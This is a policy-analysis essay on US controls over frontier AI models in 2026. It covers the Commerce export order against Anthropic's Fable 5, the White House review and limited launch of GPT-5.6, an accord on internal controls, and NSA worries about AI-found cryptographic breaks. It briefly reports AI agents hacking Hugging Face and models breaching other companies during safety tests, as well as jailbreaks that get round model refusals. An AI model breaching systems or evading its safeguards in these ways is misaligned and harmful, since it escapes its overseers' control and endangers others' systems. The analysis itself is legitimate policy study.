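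The letter is right about checking code for flaws but less convincing about complete attacks. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a similar argument in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He cites the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. But that comparison uses the older Mythos, and the version tested in May did better. Krikorian concedes that competitors had not clearly caught up. He accepts that an export control can gain time but doubts that the time makes anyone much safer while so many known flaws remain unfixed. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 97.

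Stamos also worried that if the government punishes a developer because its model helps find flaws, other developers may remove that ability from their models. Anthropic argued more broadly that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models, since every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps.

Other critics thought Anthropic was to blame. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* records that the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government should be able to block models that outside testers find too dangerous, though he had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power if Congress set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

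Krikorian's main complaint is that missing process. The government published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed and no technical finding, and it offered no independent review. A Commerce Department spokesman answered critics by pointing to how quickly officials had resolved the problem. The need for speed is a fair reason for an emergency power, because a serious jailbreak could do harm before a regulator finished a normal review. But it doesn't explain why the department gave no reasons afterwards, when it could easily have published at least a summary.

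### Allies lose access

Many foreign governments and companies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. They lost access overnight, for a reason unrelated to their conduct. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country which depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". G7 leaders met in France the following week, and Lutnick was part of the American delegation.

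A week before the order, the Trump administration issued a memorandum on AI and national security, which said that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security points out that Washington then made Anthropic disable AI systems for allied governments, which the memorandum forbids any supplier to do to the United States.

The partial return of access on 26 June did little for US allies, because the list included only American institutions. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. The R Street Institute thinks the order showed other countries why they should build their own AI, at a time when the administration wanted them to buy American systems. Building a frontier model is expensive, so most allies will keep using American ones for now. But those that can afford an alternative have a stronger reason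 to pay for it, even after the order's end, because Commerce kept the right to impose it again.

### Why the order was costly to keep

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. This was the order's largest immediate harm. American banks, software companies and federal agencies lost a tool for finding flaws. The order also barred some Anthropic researchers whom the company might need to improve the safeguards.

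The commercial stakes were high. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that it was considering a share offering as early as October. Investors in its competitors had to wonder whether those companies could face the same restrictions. Three days into the shutdown, Rozenshtein observed that both sides wanted a quick settlement, in the government's case because a long ban on a frontier model could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

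Meanwhile, the order's benefit was shrinking. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, so the order could have kept comparable abilities from foreigners for less than a year. A temporary lead more easily justifies two weeks of disruption than nine months.

The government had less disruptive ways to deal with both of its reported worries. It had already got SK Telecom removed from the Mythos programme by requesting it, and Anthropic could block Amazon's method with a new classifier. The eventual settlement used similar means, approving particular customers for Mythos 5 and restricting particular requests to Fable 5. GPS officials made a comparable change in 2000, when they stopped degrading the signal for everyone because they could instead deny it in a particular region.

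The sequence in which access returned suggests whose loss of access mattered most to the US government. American institutions and Anthropic's staff regained access first, and the general public followed within days. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

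## GPT-5.6 and the White House review of new models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export control order on Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of powerful new AI models. Before officials had settled how the review would work, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the public on 9 July.

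The administration had opposed this kind of oversight. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview alarmed officials. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* cites a New York Times report that officials then discussed a review giving the government first access to new models. Trump reportedly dropped an earlier version of the order less than two weeks before signing the final one because he feared that regulation would slow American companies in the race with China. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. In NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, David Sacks says the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying their releases.

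### What the order says

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides whether a model counts. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

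The order then describes a framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before release to the partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

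Participation is voluntary, so a developer can decline without violating the order. The order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. But officials can still use their powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites that episode as a reminder that a government can compel what companies now offer voluntarily. It adds that companies also have a business reason to cooperate, since good relations with the security agencies can lead to contracts.

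A developer that takes part gives up some control. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that companies will have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for making one. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

### Twenty approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked for the limited launch. According to Axios, this was the first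 time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own tests partly support that comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduces Sol and two cheaper, less capable models, Terra and Luna. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules.

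The restriction covered all three models, even though Luna cost a fifth as much as Sol. OpenAI found that all of them became better at hacking when they reasoned for longer, which may be why officials didn't exempt the cheaper ones.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold cites a memo in which Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Altman's version is more likely to be right, because he was writing to the employees who had to carry out the release, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the companies.

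OpenAI objected to this arrangement becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including foreign partners and those who defend computer networks. Altman accepted the testing itself, but TechCentral quotes him as writing, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. But it also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, saying tests couldn't show every way people might misuse the model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI might therefore have staggered the launch anyway, though probably starting with more than 20 customers.

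### Whether the White House gave permission

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests on GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the public two days later. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports that the company was already extending the preview to customers abroad when it made the announcement.

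A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied it, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the companies alone decide on timing and scope.

The denial is legally correct, because OpenAI didn't need a licence, but it describes what happened poorly. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request, which came while a government order was keeping Anthropic's best models offline. The voluntary framework also didn't exist yet, as OpenAI executives pointed out to reporters, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The White House's denial would be much more convincing if a developer turned down such a request and launched on schedule, and the government did nothing in response.

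Companies also didn't know which part of the government to deal with. Gold notes that the White House made the request to OpenAI, while the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

### A framework that officials kept private

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by its deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials wouldn't say what was in it. The next day, officials went through the framework with selected companies but didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies were working largely from memory. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it.

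Outsiders know about the framework from unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. The framework excludes open models. During the 30 days, few employees can use the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

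Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for testing, since safeguards can change late in development, but it undermines Sacks's claim that the 30 days need not delay a release. A company avoids delay only if the government can finish its review while the company is still working on the model. Officials had previewed GPT-5.6 for a month, but OpenAI still had to limit access for another 13 days.

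The government has a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that companies might try to "game" any benchmarks the government used. But that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as which office a developer contacts and what happens if the two sides disagree. Axios reported in September that some participants in the briefings didn't know how to engage the government either, and one source summarised the official definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

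### The trusted partners

The June order says that developers and the government will select trusted partners together. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that, by mid-July, members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme for cybersecurity, needed officials' approval. Quartz (2026) says this went well beyond the order's voluntary framework. The White House repeated that cooperation was voluntary.

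The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies wanted to join the whitelist but didn't know how the administration chose members. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

The order directs officials to help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These organisations have few security staff, so a model that finds flaws could help them a great deal if someone also helps them fix those flaws. OpenAI didn't name its first 20 partners, so outsiders can't check whether any were organisations like these.

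### Two levels of access to GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. It was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), said that paying ChatGPT customers would get access over the following days.

The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak, whose members would have less restrictive safeguards.

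OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as less dangerous than Astra, yet in June only preview participants could use it, even for harmless work such as writing a payroll program. With Astra, OpenAI restricted one ability and sold the rest. Anthropic had already divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in this way, and the Air Force did something similar when it gave civilians a less accurate GPS signal. This approach lets the public keep most of the benefit of the model, but its safety depends on the public version refusing requests for the restricted ability. If someone finds a reliable way around those refusals, OpenAI will face the same problem that Anthropic had with Fable 5.

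### The accord on internal controls

By late summer officials also worried that models might do harm before release. OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August Nolan (2026) reported that Meta was the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company during safety tests. The White House framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

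At the end of September, Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through new internal teams, work with independent auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

A few days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In mid-October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

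Members of the task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

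The accord addresses loss of control, which withholding models from the public does little to prevent. None of its commitments gives the government a say over when a model is released to the public. The accord is weak because each company hires its own auditor and the government cannot legally enforce the deadlines.

### Disagreement among the president's allies

The request to OpenAI divided people who had supported Trump's AI policy. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic on 13 June, but two weeks later he warned that the country would deviate from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* treats his warning as a response to the restrictions on both companies. He could still defend both statements because, in his account, Anthropic had refused to fix a specific fault, whereas OpenAI was cooperating and officials hadn't publicly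 identified a fault in GPT-5.6.

The best argument for the security officials is that a check before launch does less damage than a recall. Businesses that had begun using Fable 5 lost it overnight, while GPT-5.6's future customers only had to wait. But a 13-day delay uses up roughly a quarter of the seven weeks that a model typically stays in the lead, and a 30-day delay about three-fifths. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that government control over launches was "hugely bearish" for investors.

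A delay matters less to American companies if their main rivals face the same one, so fairness between firms became part of the dispute. RUSI points out that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone, and that a company the Pentagon has just called a supply chain risk can hardly refuse. Before the August briefing, Semafor noted that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. Being left out could help a small developer at first, because the government won't hold up its launches, but it becomes a disadvantage if the developer's models later improve enough to need a review that larger competitors already know how to pass.

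American restrictions don't slow Chinese developers. Axios cites two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If that is right, delaying an American model mostly hurts defenders, as security researchers said of the Anthropic order. RUSI agrees that open models have closed much of the gap, but says closed models are still better at the hardest kinds of exploitation. In that case, a delay does keep some capabilities from attackers, at least briefly. The evaluations weaken the case for restricting a model that is only as capable as earlier ones, but they are less relevant to a much more capable model, which Astra may be.

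The framework does not address Chinese open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration had considered separate measures, including making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Such measures would bring American developers revenue, but foreign attackers could still download the Chinese models.

### First use or time to prepare

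The order could give the government exclusive use of a model or give defenders time to prepare. If an intelligence agency had a model for 30 days before anyone else, it could search foreign networks for flaws that software makers would find and repair once they got the model. Those flaws would be valuable to the agency while no one else knew about them. The NSA, which sets the threshold, has an obvious interest in such flaws and has reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks. The order mentions limits on how the government may use a model during the review, but it doesn't specify them or prohibit spying.

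Most of the order, however, is about defence. It has the Treasury lead a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes fixes. TechTarget reads the Treasury's role as a sign of concern about banks. A related programme, Gold Eagle, coordinates the use of AI in cyber defence, according to The Next Web.

The handling of GPT-5.6 also suggests that the government was not holding the model back to use it first. The Commerce Department's testing centre ran the reported tests, and 20 companies had the model while the public waited. If an agency used the model secretly, the month of previews before 26 June would have been a better time to do so. But "previewing" may have meant demonstrations and meetings in which officials could not use the model freely.

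The preview was too short to give defenders much of a head start either. Maintainers had been fixing flaws far more slowly than AI models found them, so 20 companies couldn't have repaired much in 13 days. The most likely purpose was to check OpenAI's safeguards before millions of people could try to get around them. The government delayed this model because of its danger, but the order would let an agency seek first use of a later model.

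Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these motives apart.

| Evidence | If the aim is first use | If the aim is defence |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Intelligence staff used the model against foreign networks | Staff tested the model or searched American systems for flaws |
| Flaws found during the review | Agencies kept them secret | Agencies told the software's makers |
| Length of the review | The government kept sole access after testing had finished | The review ended when testing did |
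| Choice of partners | Mostly intelligence and defence contractors | Software makers, hospitals, banks and utilities |

How the government handles software flaws would be the most telling, because an agency can't keep exploiting a flaw once it's repaired everywhere. The government could publish how many flaws it found in each review and how many it reported to software makers, without identifying any of them. The logs are harder to publish, but the framework reportedly requires them, so congressional intelligence committees could ask to see them.

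## Code-breaking discoveries and the requests of the NSA

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, but it did not say what they were. The next day the New York Times reported that the agency had earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research of this kind. The disputes over Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were about who could use a model, while this one is about a mathematical result that anyone who understands it can use without the model that found it.

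A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A way to break a cipher is the clearest example of exclusive value, because it works only while the other side keeps using that cipher. In 1927 British ministers quoted intercepted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government then switched to ciphers Britain could not read. A state that can read an enemy's messages therefore has to hide both that ability and the method behind it.

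Publishing the same discovery benefits every bank, hospital and ministry that uses the cipher, because they can then replace it. But replacing a cipher takes much longer than fixing a browser bug. Manufacturers build ciphers into chips, bank cards and satellites, some of which stay in service for decades. Replacing the cipher also does not protect old messages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence agencies store encrypted data that they hope to read one day. A method of breaking a cipher therefore keeps some of its value for years after it becomes public.

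### Secret discoveries of the 1970s

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key. With public-key cryptography, each person instead publishes one key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps a second key that unscrambles it. Three researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed this idea, and the agency kept their work secret. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two people to agree on a key in 1974.

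Academics soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with the scheme that Williamson had found. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. Public-key cryptography is now the foundation of secure communication on the internet, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died.

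The other case concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the NSA and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. In 1974 IBM's designers worked out a powerful technique for analysing ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and made DES resistant to it. The NSA already knew the technique. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the agency, because publishing the reasons for the design would have revealed the technique and reduced America's advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered the technique independently and published it in 1990.

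| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by outsiders | Lead | Secret holder's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 |
| Method now called RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 |
| Method now called Diffie–Hellman | GCHQ, 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974; the NSA earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years | 1994 |

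GCHQ had found ways to build ciphers that online shopping and banking now depend on, so their value was mostly shared by the public. By most accounts GCHQ made little use of the discoveries before academics published them, so it gained very little from secrecy. It then kept its own work secret for another twenty years, although publication had left almost nothing to protect.

Differential cryptanalysis was valuable to keep secret because it worked against ciphers whose designers had never heard of it. In 1987 the Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very weak against the technique. NTT might have designed a better one if IBM had published what it knew in 1974.

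The secrecy also damaged trust in DES. The unexplained parts of the design made the cipher stronger, but critics suspected for years that they hid a weakness only the NSA could use. The agency had also pressed IBM to shorten the key, which made DES easier to attack with enough computing power, so outsiders who knew about the shorter key had good reason to suspect the rest of the design.

These four leads may not be typical. Historians know about them because outsiders made the same discoveries and the people who had kept them secret later spoke about them. Agencies may have older discoveries that nobody else has found.

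### The NSA and academic research

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that ran conferences on cryptography. He warned that presenting research on the subject could break weapons export rules, which covered technical knowledge about ciphers. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied prompting him. Hellman consulted a Stanford lawyer and presented his students' papers that October anyway. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic almost fifty years later also relied on Meyer's argument that sharing knowledge with foreigners can count as exporting it.

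In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and one from a group of Seattle inventors who had designed a voice scrambler. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests. That May, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop academics from publishing on cryptography would be unconstitutional.

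The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary review. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, which authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The arrangement worked only if everyone who saw a paper respected the agency's wishes. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on cipher design by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet. The review also did not constrain researchers abroad, such as Biham and Shamir, who worked in Israel and ended the NSA's longest known lead.

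### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's Claude models had already found many programming errors in encryption software, which programmers can correct without changing the cipher. In July 2026, the company reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that Claude could now find flaws in the mathematics of ciphers. Such a flaw affects every program that uses the cipher.

Neither of the July results threatened a system in use. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), one concerned HAWK, which was only a candidate for a future standard. The other concerned a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) found the AES result much less interesting than it sounded. AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds. Anthropic's attack covered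 a 7-round version, which researchers had attacked before.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, based on work by unreleased Claude models. They concern lattice cryptography, which governments are adopting because a large quantum computer could break RSA and similar methods if one is ever built. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the ciphers are secure because certain points in it are very hard to find. NIST, the American standards body, has adopted two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them more efficient. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an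 older method.

One of the four papers describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three support the security of unstructured lattices. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a new panel of 21 outside researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explained why the attack is not a practical threat. The attack shows that if designers made each structured component of the lattice larger, security against a quantum computer would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed and get stronger by adding components. At the sizes they use, the new attack is far slower than older attacks, which are already too slow to be practical. Even against the weakest version of either standard, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

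CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they can ever make it practical. The proofs also need more checking. Anthropic published versions that a computer can verify, but Martin notes that only AI models had checked that those versions match the claims in the papers.

Anthropic gave up little by publishing. A result that can't break anything has almost no value as a secret, while cipher designers benefit from knowing which kind of lattice looks safer. The decision to publish is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with a break that worked.

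Even a short period of secrecy caused trouble. Anthropic gave the results to several CIRG members on 16 November and also shared drafts with the US government. Over the next two weeks rumours spread, including a false claim that someone had broken RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, said publicly that major cryptocurrencies were not affected. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". His complaint is fair, because Anthropic could have said which systems were safe without revealing anything about the method.

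### What the companies told the government

On 2 December, officials announced what appear to be different discoveries. The NSA issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates policy from the White House. They confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. After discussing these with the companies, they concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the officials did not name the affected systems. The officials expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI capabilities.

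The NSA's own notice, issued the same day, was more strongly worded. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, and called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The notice and the joint statement could both be right. A weakness that puts nobody's messages at risk this week may still endanger a state secret that has to last thirty years, if an adversary has recorded the encrypted message containing it. The wording of the joint statement also leaves room for a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some way off.

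The notice was urgent partly because new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant ciphers from 1 January 2027. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the notice came 30 days before that date. But a routine reminder would not have needed to mention discoveries by AI companies. Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government's advice the same night. Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes one of the signatories, Cloudflare's chief executive Matthew Prince: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal."

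Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether officials were referring to Anthropic's lattice papers. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, carried by the Hindustan Times. The NSA's guidance fits that account, because the agency still tells organisations to adopt the lattice standards, which would be strange advice if it had just learned that they were the weak point.

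The remaining details come from unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. Two people familiar with the breakthroughs told the newspaper that these did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites and online banks. The official guidance is consistent with this, since the NSA accepts RSA with a somewhat longer key as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. The NSA also tells operators to remove several methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but this doesn't identify the weakness, because the agency had never approved those methods for national security systems and does not claim that anyone has broken them.

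Someone who reads that AI has weakened the lattice standards, and then that the government is alarmed about encryption, might connect the two stories and make the serious mistake of waiting to adopt the standards. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports a warning from the cryptographer Daniele Micciancio that waiting would leave companies with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break far more easily.

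### The reported request to pause research

There is less evidence for the NSA's request to the two companies. According to Faisal's account of a New York Times report, people familiar with the matter said the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop research on breaking encryption and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The request reportedly came weeks before the public warning. By 4 December, neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied the report. KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) says the Financial Times reported the same request, but Faisal writes that the claim comes from a single outlet. Nobody has established whether the companies agreed.

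Faisal cites an account in The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have been responding to the NSA or acting on his own initiative.

If the Times is right, the agency did not try to stop all publication, because Anthropic released its lattice papers some weeks after the request. Officials had seen drafts and may have judged them harmless.

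A pause goes further than withholding a result because it aims to prevent the discovery, so that there is nothing to leak or steal. But the companies would also stop learning which ciphers are strong, and this work can be reassuring, as it was in Anthropic's three papers supporting unstructured lattices. The NSA has reportedly spent months using AI to test encryption standards and has kept the results to itself. If the companies paused, the agency would know more than they do about the ciphers everyone relies on.

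The NSA is in a better position than it was in the 1980s, when it had to persuade a whole academic field and saw papers only after authors had written them. In 2026 a few companies own the most capable models, and after the June order against Anthropic, they would find it harder to refuse a request than academics did.

### Whether secrecy gives users enough time

The case for secrecy is that users need years to change their ciphers, and a published break would expose them in the meantime. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange on their most important systems, until 2031 to protect digital signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to finish the rest.

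Suppose users need four years to replace a cipher, and a hostile state would find the same break on its own after two. If the finder keeps quiet, that state can read messages for the last two of the four years. Publishing lets attackers read them immediately and until the replacement is complete, so it reduces the period of exposure only if it gets users to finish in less than two years. In general, publishing reduces exposure only when it shortens the replacement by more than the finder's lead over the hostile state.

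Secrecy is clearly better when the discoverer has a sixteen-year lead, as with differential cryptanalysis, because users would finish replacing the broken encryption long before anyone else found the break. If the lead is only seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models, publication would be better if it shortened a four-year replacement effort by more than seven months. But a lead in one discovery can be longer than a lead in general capability, because a rival with an equally good model still has to look in the right place.

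This comparison treats every year of exposure as equally harmful, which favours publication too much. A published method reaches every criminal who can use it, but a hostile intelligence service that finds it privately will probably save it for valuable targets to avoid detection. Most people would therefore be safer if the method were kept secret, even if the service found it quite soon, though diplomats and weapons designers might not be.

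Keeping a discovery secret is least useful for protecting messages that an adversary has already recorded. If a message must stay confidential for ten years, a lead of two or four years does not protect it. Only the lead in differential cryptanalysis lasted at least ten years.

The December warning was meant to make organisations act as quickly as they would if the discovery were published, without revealing the weakness. The government told everyone to hurry but didn't say why. This can work if organisations believe the warning, but it has two drawbacks. Rivals now know that there is something to find, and researchers often solve a problem faster once they know that a solution exists. And organisations that don't know which cipher is weak can't tell what to replace first. Knowing where to start would help operators of critical infrastructure most. Chris Hickman, the chief security officer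 of the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that these operators may lack the money and staff to move as fast as they need to.

### Rediscovery and public scrutiny

The argument for disclosure depends heavily on how soon others will find the same thing. The official statements refer to discoveries by more than one AI company. If both OpenAI and Anthropic had breakthroughs, as the Financial Times reported, at least two teams were making progress on breaking encryption at about the same time, though they may have found different things. CIRG also mentions a separate set of recent attacks on structured lattices that used a mathematical result from OpenAI. Two companies' work had led to the same family of ciphers by different routes. This suggests that the first discoverer's lead will be closer to GCHQ's few years than to the NSA's sixteen, and perhaps much shorter.

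Disclosure also lets outsiders check what officials tell them. AES is trusted partly because it has withstood 25 years of public attacks and partly because the NSA tested it in secret, but outsiders can inspect only the public attacks. They have reason to want more than the NSA's word. In 2006 NIST standardised a random-number generator that the NSA had designed for use in encryption software. Researchers soon showed that it could contain a backdoor, and NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had put one there.

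The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so it can both gain from a secret break and fear one. In December it joined a public call for everyone to upgrade, which suggests that fear was the stronger motive. If it had mainly wanted to exploit the weakness, it would have said nothing, as it did about differential cryptanalysis. The upgrade will eventually protect foreigners too, since many of them use the same American browsers and cloud services. But the agency can still use the discovery on recorded messages and on anyone who is slow to upgrade. If it controls the small research team that the Times described, it will also learn of later breaks first, and may decide not to warn anyone.

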